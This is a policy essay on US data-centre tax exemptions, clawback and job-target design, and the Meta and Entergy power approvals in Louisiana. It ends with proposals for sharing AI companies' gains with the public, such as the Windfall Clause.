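Ohio's tax department expected the state's data centre tax exemption to cost $136 million in 2025. It cost $1.6 billion, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*. Other states have also revised their figures, though not always upwards.

| State | Earlier official estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $136 million for 2025 | $1.6 billion for 2025 |
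| Texas | $14.6 million for the 2014–15 budget | $3.3 billion projected for the 2028–29 budget |
| Virginia | $80 million to $100 million a year | $4.05 billion over the five years to June 2025, or about $810 million a year |
| Washington, urban counties only | $46.4 million for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 | $42.4 million for 2023 to 2026 |

Only the Ohio row compares a forecast with the result for the same year. The Texas figures are fourteen years apart, and the legislature widened the exemption in between. JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025) attributes Virginia's increase to better reporting as well as to new data centres, so part of the increase is a cost that officials had not counted before. (Virginia's audit body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, has the same initials as Washington's.) In Washington's urban counties, companies saved less from 2023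 to 2026 than the state had expected them to save in two years.

Ohio forecasters had projected the exemption's cost from past use, Fortune reported, but past use was a poor guide once companies began building for AI. Texas forecasters misjudged both the number of projects and their size. Brad Reynolds, the comptroller's chief revenue estimator, told senators that nine projects had to invest a combined $2.7 billion to qualify and invested more than $9.1 billion (Gainey, 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits*). Under an uncapped exemption, the cost to the state rises with every extra dollar a company spends, whereas under a grant programme the state would get the extra investment for the same money. A legislature could avoid this rise by capping the total relief each year or the relief for each project.

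On 27 May 2026 Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, directed the chair of the Tax Credit Authority to pause new exemptions while a legislative committee studied the industry. The Vindicator's *Pause on data center tax breaks brings mixed views* (2026) reports that the order followed news coverage of the exemptions' cost in 2025. The authority could still consider one existing request at its June meeting, according to Signal Ohio. The pause left earlier agreements in force. Some of those, with Amazon, Meta and Google, can run for 40 years, according to Direct Message News' *Ohio's data center tax break cost the state $1.57 billion in 2025* (2026).

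Ohio's legislature was then due to vote on a bill that would have made future breaks smaller, but it abruptly dropped the vote in its last scheduled session before the November elections, Signal Akron reported. The bill would have left existing exemptions alone. The exemptions cost local governments in Ohio $446 million in local sales taxes in 2025, on top of the state's loss.

### What governments received in return

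The Texas Tribune's *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers* (Cobler and Keemahill, 2026) examined 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centres. It found that the agreements guaranteed 465 jobs in total, about 14 for each data centre, and that roughly half had no job terms. The cities and counties gave up more than $1 billion in taxes, or over $2 million for each guaranteed job. KRGV's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers* (2026) reports that companies often negotiated privately through shell companies. This secrecy makes it hard for residents to object before the vote.

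The review measured what local governments could enforce, so it is weak evidence of how many people the data centres will employ. Meta alone expects to create 300 jobs in El Paso, six times as many as its agreement requires. Some councils may also have cared more about new taxable property than about jobs. But a council that wanted jobs and did not require them in the contract has no remedy if the company fails to create them.

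Washington State's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee compared the use of a sales-tax exemption for data centres, offered since 2022 in the counties around Seattle, with the legislature's goals, which included creating or keeping jobs. Data-centre owners and tenants saved an estimated $42.4 million. They reported 53 permanent jobs at what the state calls a family wage, and nearly 300 temporary construction jobs. Companies used the exemption only to refurbish old data centres, not to build new ones, so the committee recommended letting it expire.

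When the auditors presented their findings on 2 December 2026, the analyst Eric Whitaker told the committee that companies would probably have invested without the tax break. Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Gerry Pollet, put the cost at about $275,000 per job. That figure divides a single year's lost revenue, $14.6 million, by all 53 jobs. Over the whole period, the cost was about $800,000 per job. If Whitaker is right, most of those jobs would have existed without the tax break. The companies reported the job count themselves, and the state's revenue department has not yet verified it.

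Virginia, the country's largest data-centre market, has had much better results. Its auditors estimated that each $1 million of forgone sales tax generated 29 jobs and added $6 million to the state's economy, according to Scott (2026), in *JLARC*. They had earlier ranked the exemption second-best among Virginia's incentives, Cardinal News (2026) reported. Yet the state recovered only 22 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). These findings are compatible because the state collects only a small part of any increase in people's income as tax. A legislator who supports the exemption has to believe that the gain to residents is worth the loss to the budget.

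The Virginia estimate depends on additionality, the share of investment that would not have come to the state without the exemption. In 2019 the commission put that share at 90 per cent for companies using the exemption. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies of business incentives in 2018 and concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of only 2 to 25 per cent of the companies that receive it. If the latest Virginia estimate assumes 90 per cent and the true figure is 25 per cent, each $1 million produced about eight jobs rather than 29.

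Data centres may well respond to tax more than most businesses do, because they spend an unusually large share of their money on taxable equipment and can serve many customers from either side of a state line. But a company choosing a site also needs power, land and fast connections to other networks, and Northern Virginia had an exceptional network before the AI boom. I don't expect a state without those advantages to match Virginia's result.

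### The case for the breaks

Supporters of the tax breaks point first to construction jobs. Electricians, pipefitters and other building workers may spend years on a large campus, and Meta expects more than 4,000 of them in El Paso at the peak. A PwC study commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, found that the industry directly supported more than 103,000 jobs in Texas in 2024. According to Virginia Business, Virginia's economic development agency cites an estimate of 74,000 jobs in that state. Both figures cover the whole industry, including data centres that companies would have built without a tax break.

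The local tax base is a stronger argument. In Quincy, a small town in rural Washington with many data centres, the property-tax rate fell from $3.12 per $1,000 of value in 2006 to $0.88 in 2025, according to MRSC, which advises the state's local governments. That would cut the bill on a $300,000 house from $936 to about $263. Residents can see this kind of gain on their own bills, though rising values for other property can also push a rate down, so the data centres may not account for the whole drop.

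Texas may see something similar on a larger scale. In *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue*, Cobler (2026) reports on a study that projects $5.1 billion a year in local tax revenue from data centres by 2028, even though the companies would keep billions more through tax breaks. A state sales-tax exemption can therefore be a good deal for a county, which collects property tax on the new buildings, but a poor one for the state, which loses money it would have spent on services elsewhere.

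Supporters also argue that a state cannot safely stop offering the exemption on its own. When DeWine paused Ohio's exemption, the state's chamber of commerce and labour unions warned that projects would go to other states. DeWine himself defended the roughly $37 billion that companies had invested in Ohio's data centres in 2024 and 2025. At Ohio's rate of 5.75 per cent, the tax that the state gave up in those two years also corresponds to about $37 billion of purchases. The investment may therefore consist largely of these untaxed purchases, and much of the money probably went to chip and server makers outside Ohio.

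If every state dropped its tax breaks at once, most data centres would still be built somewhere in the country and the states together would collect more tax, but no state can arrange that by itself. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has suggested cancelling out the benefit to companies with a federal tax equal to 100 per cent of any state or local incentive for a data centre. As of September, he had not introduced a bill, according to Direct Message News. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, is prepared to act alone. In December he proposed ending the state's last exemption for new data centres and barring public agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about such projects, according to Robinson in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*.

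### How a clawback works

A clawback applies only after a company has missed its target, so it does not make a bad tax break good. In a 1990 article, the economists Larry Ledebur and Douglas Woodward distinguished clawbacks from three related tools: penalties, which charge the company extra; rescissions, which cancel future relief; and recalibrations, which adjust the relief to changed conditions. El Paso's agreement with Meta has a clawback if the company invests too little, but a shortfall in jobs only reduces that year's relief.

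A clawback starts with a target, and the target's definitions matter as much as its number. According to a bill summary from the Washington State Legislature, the state's rural exemption requires a company to create new permanent jobs within six years, each for 40 hours a week and paid at 150 per cent of the county's income per person. The number of jobs required depends on the size of the building. Without such definitions, a company could count part-time staff, contractors or people it had moved from another site. A good target also states how long the jobs must last, since a company could otherwise hire people for the inspection and dismiss them afterwards.

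Washington requires companies to file an annual tax performance report. In Texas, a company states its planned investment when it applies, and the comptroller audits it later. The company has five years to meet its targets and receives the exemption during that time.

Somebody then has to verify the reports, and Texas has fallen behind. By July 2026 the comptroller had audited only 20 of 138 certified data centres, partly because most were still within their first five years. But the office expected to certify about ten more each month, so it would have to audit about 120 a year to keep up. Auditors could make the work easier by checking a company's job count against the payroll records filed for unemployment insurance, which wouldn't require a site visit.

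The next step is a finding of breach. In Texas, the breaches included the missing jobs, one building that was too small, and one power agreement that had fallen through. Reynolds told senators that some companies had struggled to justify employing even 20 people. A contract should specify who makes the finding, how long the company has to correct the problem, and whether officials are then required to act or only allowed to.

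The last step is recovering the money, and a company can make this difficult by signing the contract through a subsidiary with few assets or by transferring the project to a new owner. A guarantee from the parent company, or a bond that pays out on default, deals with both problems. A company that saves $10 million a year for five years and then repays $50 million without interest has still had an interest-free loan, worth about $5 million at an interest rate of 5 per cent. In one Texas case, a company voluntarily gave up its certification, and the state ordered it to repay nearly $5.6 million.

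### Proportional recovery and thresholds

Suppose a company receives a $100 million subsidy, promises 500 jobs and delivers 350. Under a proportional clawback, it repays the share of the subsidy that matches the share of jobs missing:

recovery = $100 million × (150 ÷ 500) = $30 million

Under a threshold clawback, a company repays its whole tax break if it creates less than a set share of the jobs it promised, and nothing if it reaches that share. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the company needed 400 jobs, so it repays the full $100 million. With a threshold of 60 per cent, it needed only 300 and repays nothing. The same shortfall can therefore cost the company $30 million, $100 million or nothing, depending on the clawback terms in its contract.

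| Jobs delivered | Proportional | 80 per cent threshold | 60 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | $10 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| 400 | $20 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| 399 | $20.2 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| 350 | $30 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| 299 | $40.2 million | $100 million | $100 million |

Under the 80 per cent threshold, a company that promised 500 jobs keeps its $100 million once it reaches 400, and gains nothing more by filling the other 100. A company with 395 workers therefore has a strong reason to hire five more, or to dispute who counts as a worker. If a company has 350 workers and no hope of reaching 400, the threshold gives it no reason to keep them. Officials may also hesitate to demand $100 million from a company that came close, as the company's lawyers will know.

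Proportional recovery avoids the sudden jump because the company repays $200,000 for each missing job, whether it is the first or the hundredth. The weakness is that the company may prefer to repay the money if a worker would cost more than $200,000 over the period the job has to last. The town then gets a refund instead of the jobs it wanted, and a partial refund may not cover any money the town spent on roads.

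A contract can combine the two designs. It might forgive the first 5 per cent of a shortfall, recover relief in proportion down to half the promised jobs, and take back all the relief if jobs fall below that level. A government can also cut relief more than proportionally. El Paso's relief falls by a tenth for each job missing out of 50, five times the proportional rate.

### Foxconn in Wisconsin

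A government can withhold a subsidy more easily than it can recover one it has already paid. In November 2017 Wisconsin signed a contract with Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer that planned to invest $10 billion in a factory for large display screens and employ up to 13,000 people. The state offered up to $2.85 billion in refundable tax credits, meaning it would pay Foxconn cash if the credits exceeded the tax the company owed. A separate sales-tax exemption was worth perhaps $150 million more.

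Wisconsin agreed to pay Foxconn tax credits worth 17 per cent of eligible wages and 15 per cent of eligible capital spending, but only for years in which the company reached a minimum number of jobs. Foxconn missed the 2018 minimum of 260. For 2019 it needed 520 jobs and claimed 550, but the state's development agency counted only 281 that qualified. The agency also objected that Foxconn was not building the factory described in the contract. Wisconsin paid no credits for either year.

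In April 2021 Wisconsin and Foxconn signed a much smaller deal, for 1,454 jobs, $672 million of investment and up to $80 million in credits. The maximum subsidy fell from about $219,000 per promised job to $55,000. Later that year Foxconn qualified for its first credits, worth $28.8 million. If Wisconsin had paid in advance, it would have been trying to recover a very large sum from a company that could dispute every headcount and could leave.

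The credits were only part of the public cost. The state had improved highways for the project. Racine County and Mount Pleasant, the village where Foxconn planned to build, had borrowed heavily to buy land and install water and sewer lines. Dozens of households had to move. The 2021 deal did not return that money or those homes. However, Foxconn had guaranteed to pay local property taxes as if its site were worth at least $1.4 billion, whatever it built there, which gave the village some protection. Microsoft began building an AI data centre on part of the land in 2023, so the pipes and roads may yet pay for themselves, though nobody was counting on this in 2017.

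A data centre's sales-tax exemption saves the company money with each purchase, even if the promised jobs do not exist yet. A state could instead collect the tax and refund it once the jobs exist. Companies would dislike waiting and would probably ask for a larger subsidy to compensate, but the state would hold the money during any dispute over whether they had created the jobs.

### Recovery and profit sharing under the CHIPS Act

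The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for incentives to build semiconductor factories in the United States. The law requires the Commerce Department to set a target date for each major project to finish. If the company misses that date, the department can recover the grant progressively, up to the full amount, unless it accepts that the delay was outside the company's control. A company can also lose the whole grant if it substantially expands advanced chipmaking in China within ten years, or knowingly shares sensitive technology with certain foreign entities.

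Commerce added a profit-sharing term for companies receiving more than $150 million. If a project earns much more than the company forecast in its application, the company pays the government part of the excess, up to 75 per cent of its grant. Each contract sets its own share and threshold, but suppose a company receives $1 billion and agrees to hand over a fifth of any cash flow above $12 billion. If the project generates $14 billion, the government gets $400 million. The most it could receive is $750 million. California had no similar term when Gilead paid $4.7 billion for a company built on research the state had funded.

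Profit sharing also gives a company a reason not to exaggerate how much help it needs. An applicant that forecasts low profits to win a larger grant is more likely to exceed the forecast and owe money later. A clawback does not have this effect because it applies only when a project goes badly.

The government gave up both protections in its best-known case. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from CHIPS grants that Intel had won but not yet received. The deal also cancelled the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion that Intel had already been paid. Taxpayers will gain if Intel's shares rise, possibly by much more than the profit-sharing cap allowed. But the grants were meant to get factories built, and as a shareholder the government would profit from a decision to delay an expensive factory if that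 raised the share price.

### How often governments enforce clawbacks

No national record shows how often American governments find that a company has broken its subsidy terms and recover the money. The closest thing to a survey of the rules is a 2012 review by Good Jobs First, which covered 238 state subsidy programmes. About nine in ten required companies to report on jobs or other results, but in nearly a third of those the agency did not check the reports independently. Three-quarters of the programmes had some way to penalise a company that fell short. The review is old, and having a penalty in the rules does not mean that an agency has used it.

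At least 14 states do not disclose how much revenue they lose to data-centre tax breaks, according to a Good Jobs First report that Hong cites. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out what share of a subsidy a state has recovered.

Where auditors do look, they find many missed targets. In Virginia, JLARC's 2025 review found that most completed projects with state incentives met their investment goals but missed their job and wage goals. In Texas, six of the 20 data centres the comptroller reviewed were in breach. That rate may not hold for all 138 certified data centres, because the comptroller may have started with the oldest or most doubtful. But at least four of the six breaches were of a requirement for 20 or 40 jobs, which is tiny relative to the investment.

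Officials have understandable reasons to waive a clawback. A company in trouble may close if it has to repay, and its remaining workers would lose their jobs. A recession or a pandemic can make a fair target impossible to meet. Lawsuits cost money, and the city may lose. Officials also worry about their reputation with the next investor, as El Paso's mayor did, and those who announced the deal may not want to draw attention to its failure.

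Ohio's settlement with General Motors shows how these motives can produce a compromise. GM had received more than $60 million in state tax credits in return for keeping its Lordstown car plant open until at least 2027, but it closed the plant in 2019. The state could have demanded all of the money back, but in 2020 the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, which also approves data-centre exemptions, settled for $28 million and a promise from GM to spend $12 million in the area. By then GM was building a battery factory nearby that was expected to create about 1,100 jobs. The settlement may have been sensible for the region, but other companies also learned from it that full repayment was negotiable.

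A legislature could allow for such cases without leaving the whole decision to the officials who made the deal. It could require automatic recovery unless a separate body grants a waiver, and make that body publish the amount waived, the reason and any new promise accepted in exchange. GM's $12 million would then have needed its own target and deadline.

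## Benefit promises in energy approvals for data centres

Tax relief reduces what a data centre pays to the public. An energy approval can raise other people's electricity bills, because they share an electricity system with the data centre. When a state utility commission lets a utility build a power plant for a data centre, it also decides who may have to pay for the plant over the next 20 or 30 years.

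In Louisiana, a single utility can own the power plants and sell electricity to everyone in its area. Before approving a new plant, the commission normally considers whether customers need it, whether a cheaper option would do, and whether it serves the public interest. Once the commission approves a plant, the utility can recover the construction cost through its rates, plus a profit on its investment, which gives it a reason to build more. Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, may earn a profit of about 9.7 per cent, according to *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* (Arbaje, 2026).

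"The public interest" is broad enough to include jobs and tax revenue, so a developer's promise about employment can influence a decision about gas plants.

### When a data centre uses less power than expected

A power plant costs much the same to own whether or not anyone uses its electricity. Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on plants for one data centre, and the plants cost $300 million a year to own. The utility sets a price that recovers this $300 million if the data centre uses all the power it asked for. If the data centre uses only 60 per cent, it pays $180 million, and the utility's million other customers may have to cover the remaining $120 million, or $120 each per year.

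A minimum bill reduces the gap:

shortfall = yearly fixed cost × (1 − the share used or the minimum share, whichever is larger)

With a minimum of 85 per cent, the data centre pays $255 million, which leaves $45 million, or $45 for each of the others.

The length of the contract also matters. If the plants last 30 years, the utility writes off their cost evenly, and the data centre leaves after 15, then $1.5 billion of the construction cost would still have to be written off. Other customers might need the plants by then. David Dismukes, an energy economist who has testified for consumer advocates, told Straight Arrow News (*Meta fights order to disclose job, power figures*) that Louisiana's region is short of capacity and that some new plants would make sense even without a data centre. But he said that a utility has "no skin in the game" if it builds too much, because its customers pay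 for the mistake.

### Five hundred jobs and three gas plants

In December 2024 Meta announced a $10 billion data centre in Richland Parish, a poor farming area in north-east Louisiana. Meta projected "500 or more direct new jobs" there and 5,000 construction workers at the peak, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*. The agency itself estimated that the project would create more than 1,000 indirect jobs. The site now houses Hyperion, Meta's largest cluster of computers for training AI.

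The job promise became a condition of only one approval, the one for a property tax cut. Under the tax agreement, Meta would make payments in place of the usual tax and could save as much as 80 per cent. Businessweek reported that the targets were 300 full-time jobs by 2031 and 500 by 2035, with average pay of at least 150 per cent of the state average. If Meta misses them, the tax cut shrinks but the agreement stays in force.

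The 500 jobs may be defined more broadly than the announcement suggested. The *Term Sheet* (2024) from NWLFA, the public authority offering the tax cut, made the company "and/or its affiliates" responsible for creating and maintaining jobs "in the State", but required the investment to be in the parish. Unless the final agreement is narrower, a full-time job in Baton Rouge, some 150 miles away, could count towards Meta's target.

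In August 2025, the Louisiana Public Service Commission voted four to one to let Entergy build three gas plants with a combined capacity of about 2,200 megawatts, more than twice what New Orleans uses on a hot summer day. The commission had expected to vote in October, after a recommendation from an administrative law judge, who hears the evidence in such cases. But Entergy reached a settlement with several of the other parties and asked for an earlier vote.

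The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025) record that Commissioner Foster Campbell, who proposed the approval, called it a chance to bring "stimulus and jobs" to one of the poorest parts of the state and praised the settlement's conditions for protecting other customers. Jobs were therefore a reason for the approval, but the protections he cited concerned electricity bills. Another commissioner, Jean-Paul Coussan, cited 500 operational jobs when he explained his vote, New Louisiana reported.

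*Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project* (Muller, 2025) quotes Campbell as saying, "This is something I'm willing to take a chance on." Meta had not guaranteed that the jobs would be permanent and described them only as "operational". Neither Meta nor its local subsidiary had taken part in the proceedings. Davante Lewis, who cast the only vote against, had supported the data centre but said there were too many things he couldn't verify.

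The case for approval rested on more than jobs. The commission's consultants had studied the plan for ten months and supported it. The settlement's signatories included the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and Walmart, a large electricity customer with good reason to worry about rates. One of the consultants, Lane Sisung, told commissioners that Meta would cover the whole cost of the three plants.

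However, Meta's contract with Entergy was for 15 years, roughly half the life of a gas plant. Sisung thought it possible but unlikely that other customers would have to pay if Meta left when the contract ended. Entergy also claimed the right to change the contract without the commission's permission, as long as it gave notice. Logan Burke, who runs the consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, objected that the settlement left customers "at the mercy of a nonpublic contract between two corporations", S&P Global reported.

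On the day of the vote, a company called Beignet Investor registered in Delaware. It was part of a new arrangement between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl, in which Meta sold 80 per cent of the data centre and leased it back for an initial four years, much as it later did in El Paso. Earthjustice, an environmental law group representing the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, accused Meta of keeping the arrangement secret while the commission was still considering the case, in its *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*. The commission declined to investigate, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

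Earthjustice warned that Meta could leave after four years and that customers could have to pay for the gas plants. But ending a lease does not by itself end a power contract. Under the new arrangement, Meta guarantees the rent and other payments to Blue Owl. Entergy's customers need an equally firm guarantee of the electricity payments, whoever owns the building.

### The expansion and Entergy's $2.65 billion

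In July 2026 Meta raised its planned investment to more than $50 billion and its job projection to about 1,000, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Projected jobs per billion dollars had fallen from 50 to 20. Planned capacity had grown from about 2,600 megawatts to as much as 7,500, according to figures in WWNO's *Judge sends Meta subpoena fight to full Public Service Commission* (2026).

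The state has given Meta sales-tax exemptions worth roughly $3.3 billion over 20 years, according to Capital B's *Meta’s data center will be the biggest in the U.S*. If all 1,000 jobs are created, the exemptions will come to about $3.3 million per job, not counting the property-tax cut.

Some local benefits have already arrived. In a July post by Meta (2026), the superintendent of Richland Parish's schools said that a teacher bonus had grown from $10,000 one year to more than $50,000 the next. The money came from sales tax on the construction boom. The gain is large and measurable, but it will probably shrink when construction ends, and it depends on the parish's tax receipts rather than on a promise from Meta.

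Entergy wants to build seven more gas plants, along with batteries and transmission lines. It argues that this would help its other customers because Meta would pay part of the cost of running the whole system. Entergy estimates the gain at $2.65 billion over 20 years. About $2 billion would come from the new agreement and $650 million from the earlier one, according to Richland Today's *Entergy, Meta agreement expected to bring billions in savings* (2026). Shared equally among Entergy Louisiana's roughly one million customers, the gain would be about $11 a month each.

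The estimated gain from the new agreement is a small difference between two large numbers. Arbaje, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that Entergy expects $30.4 billion in revenue and $28.5 billion in costs, which leaves $1.9 billion. That gain depends on Meta renewing its contract after 20 years. If Meta leaves instead, the gain falls to $991 million, which a 3.5 per cent increase in costs would eliminate.

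Arbaje points out that the estimated construction cost of the first phase has already risen by 11.7 per cent. But Meta's minimum charges under the new contract include the yearly cost of construction, so Meta should pay more too. Lower demand and higher running costs are a greater danger, because the minimum charges do not cover everything.

They leave out the fuel adjustment clause, a charge through which Entergy recovers the cost of fuel, gas transport and major maintenance from all its customers. Meta's share of that charge would depend on how much electricity it used. Maintenance alone would cost about $10.3 million a year at each of the seven plants, or $72 million in total, and Entergy would also pay to reserve space on gas pipelines. If Meta used less power than it forecast, its share would fall, but many of these costs would not. Arbaje notes that Entergy did not test how lower demand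 would affect its estimate.

The contract also ends before customers have finished paying for the plants. Entergy expects to have written off about 75 per cent of the cost of the plants and batteries by the end of the 20 years. Arbaje calculates that about $3.4 billion would remain. That sum is not necessarily a loss, since the plants would still work and might serve other customers well, but those customers would bear the risk that the plants were no longer worth the money. If Meta left early, Entergy could ask to keep the plants and charge customers for the remaining cost.

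Entergy's chief executive, Phillip May, says Meta is paying the full cost of the infrastructure it needs "during the 20-year term of its service agreement". That is compatible with Arbaje's figures for construction, because most of the $3.4 billion would fall due after the term ends. The two sides disagree about running costs during the term.

### The fight over Meta's records

Entergy applied under a faster procedure that Governor Jeff Landry promoted and the commission adopted in December 2025. Under this "lightning" initiative, the judge hears evidence but makes no final recommendation, and Entergy does not have to seek competing bids. The main justification for the faster approvals is the jobs and economic development that the projects are supposed to bring.

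Joly's warning about officials who become advocates for a promise applies here. *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026), an investigation into motions that supported Meta and the carmaker Hyundai, reports that an Entergy vice-president twice wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions.

When the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists asked Entergy to support Meta's projections for jobs and electricity demand, Entergy referred them to Meta's own claims. Meta was not a party to the case, so the groups could not formally question it. In July 2026 the administrative law judge, Melanie Verzwyvelt, granted them a subpoena for Meta's records on investment, permanent jobs and power needs. She reasoned that the number of jobs was relevant to whether the project served the public interest, which the commission would have to decide.

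Meta argued that the records were neither relevant nor necessary, and that releasing them could expose trade secrets. Entergy and the commission's own staff had also opposed the subpoena. Coussan, the commissioner who had cited 500 jobs a year earlier, said that disclosure "would send a chilling effect to businesses across America" that wanted to work in Louisiana, Capital B reported.

Meta's objection has some merit for electricity demand, because a detailed forecast could show competitors how many chips Meta plans to install and when. However, commissions often let the parties read such material under a confidentiality agreement. The objection is much weaker for jobs, since Meta had already published a total. If job numbers are irrelevant to the decision, commissioners should not use them to justify it.

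On 12 August the commission voted three to one, with Campbell absent, to reverse the judge's ruling and cancel the subpoena, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 12, 2026 Open Session* (2026). Coussan proposed the motion and Lewis opposed it. WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026) reported that Meta's lawyer declined to answer questions at the meeting. Business Report's *Meta prevails as Louisiana regulators block disclosure of data center expansion records* pointed out that the groups must now challenge the projections without seeing the records behind them.

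Approving power plants without that evidence could be expensive. Lewis asked what would happen if Meta had miscalculated and needed five plants rather than seven. On Entergy's figures, the seven plants would cost about $12.9 billion, so two unnecessary ones would waste roughly $3.7 billion. A parish can still reduce Meta's tax cut if a job count in 2035 falls short, but the commission cannot reverse the construction of a power plant.

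In late September the two groups asked a state court in Baton Rouge to overturn the decision on the subpoena (Arbaje, 2026, *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta*). Landowners who say Entergy has threatened to take land for Meta's power lines have sued the commission over its faster procedure (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy wants their land for Meta's power lines*). The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on 16 December. Opponents have asked a judge to stop that vote, arguing that the commission adopted the faster procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

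### What a large-load tariff can secure

Meta and Entergy negotiated their contract privately. A large-load tariff instead sets public terms for every customer above a certain size, so a commission can settle the main protections before any particular developer promises jobs. Ohio's utility commission approved such a tariff for AEP Ohio in July 2025, covering new data centres that need more than 25 megawatts.

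| Part of the tariff | Risk it addresses | AEP Ohio's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum bill | The customer reserves far more power than it uses | Payment for at least 85 per cent of the capacity it reserved |
| Contract length | The customer leaves before it has paid for the equipment | Up to 12 years, including as many as four in which demand builds up |
| Collateral | The customer goes bankrupt | Proof that it can pay, with security from customers that lack strong credit |
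| Exit fee | The customer cancels the project or leaves early | A fee if it cancels or cannot meet its obligations |

Each part depends on the others. A minimum bill does little to protect the utility if the customer can leave after a year, as does an exit fee if the customer is a subsidiary with no assets. The minimum bill in the earlier example was $255 million a year. If the exit fee were three years' minimum bills, a customer that left after ten years would owe $765 million. But $2 billion of the plants' cost would remain, so the utility would still have to find other customers for their power.

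After the tariff took effect, data centres' requests for power from AEP Ohio quickly fell from more than 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. Many of the withdrawn requests were probably duplicates, because developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing one site. Some may have been real projects that went elsewhere. In either case, AEP Ohio no longer had to plan for customers who would not commit to paying.

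The fall in requests does not show that anyone's bill went down. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but does not own the plants that generate it, so its tariff mainly protects other customers from paying for unused lines and substations. New data centres can still push up the market price of power across the region. Data-centre companies objected that the tariff singled out their industry when a large factory could create the same risk. The objection is fair in principle, though few factories ask for as much power as a large data centre.

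Entergy's new contract with Meta has some of the same features but lasts longer, at 20 years, because it must also pay for power plants.

Neither the tariff nor the contract makes a developer's energy supply depend on jobs. A minimum bill is easy to enforce because a meter records the customer's demand and the utility sends an invoice every month. The bill is the same whether a data centre employs 1,000 people or 50. A commission's powers apply mainly to the utility, not the developer. Cutting off a data centre's electricity because it had hired too few people would also leave other customers to cover the unpaid costs that the tariff is meant to protect them from.

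A commission could still treat the promises more carefully. It could refuse to count jobs as a benefit unless the developer submitted evidence that others could question. It could also approve plants in stages, as Arbaje recommends for Louisiana. For example, it might allow two of the seven plants now and the others once the data centre's metered demand reached an agreed level. Later approvals would then depend on whether Meta's forecast was coming true, though Meta might have to wait longer for power.

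### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge and federal orders

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026. They promised to build, bring or buy the new power supply that their data centres need, and to pay its full cost. They also promised to pay for grid upgrades and to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, under which they would pay for the power reserved for them whether or not they used it. The pledge also includes commitments to hire and train local people and to make backup generators available when the grid is short of power.

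The promise to pay for unused power resembles a minimum bill, but the pledge specifies no percentage, contract length, collateral, exit fee or penalties. A household whose bill rises because of a data centre cannot use the pledge to get its money back. In Earthjustice's response, one of its Louisiana clients called the pledge a "publicity stunt" and said that the state's commission would ultimately have to enforce it. The commission can do so only by writing the promises into its own orders or into a tariff.

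The best evidence of compliance would be contracts made after the pledge, and Meta's new contract with Entergy is a partial test. Its minimum charges for construction, financing and fixed upkeep are consistent with the pledge. The shared fuel and maintenance costs, and the $3.4 billion that might remain after 20 years, are harder to reconcile with paying the full cost. The pledge may have had little influence even on the terms that comply, because Entergy and Meta announced their agreement within about a month of the pledge's signing and had probably negotiated much of it beforehand.

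The federal government has firmer powers over the transmission grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider rules for connecting customers that need more than 20 megawatts. In June 2026 FERC issued orders to the regional grid operators, which run the grid across much of the country. Federal rules can affect how quickly a data centre connects to the grid and how much it pays for new lines. But federal law leaves retail rates and the approval of power plants largely to the states, so Louisiana's commission must still decide whether Entergy can build the seven plants and charge its customers for them.

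## Agreements that share AI's gains with the public

A large-load tariff can keep a data centre's costs off other customers' electricity bills, but it gives those customers nothing extra if the developer prospers. A benefit-sharing agreement can give them a share of the gains, provided that it names what the developer will share. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things companies mean by "democratising" the technology: letting more people use it, letting more people help build it, spreading the profits, and giving the public a say in decisions about it. A company can offer one without the others, for example by giving users free accounts but no share of the profits, or by giving a town money but no say over which models the company releases.

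| What the public receives | Usual form | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | A contract to give away part of very large profits | The body that the contract names to receive the money |
| Ownership | Shares in the developer | The fund or foundation that holds the shares |
| Access | Free or cheap use of a product | The public body that signed for it |
| Local services | Money for parks, training or fire engines | The city or community group that signed |

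A promise to benefit "all of humanity" names nobody who could go to court over it.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the most detailed plan for sharing profit. It proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of any future profits on a scale that no company has yet earned. It defines a windfall as profits of roughly 1 per cent of the world's annual economic output. The companies would sign the contract with a "distributor", an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the benefit of people around the world.

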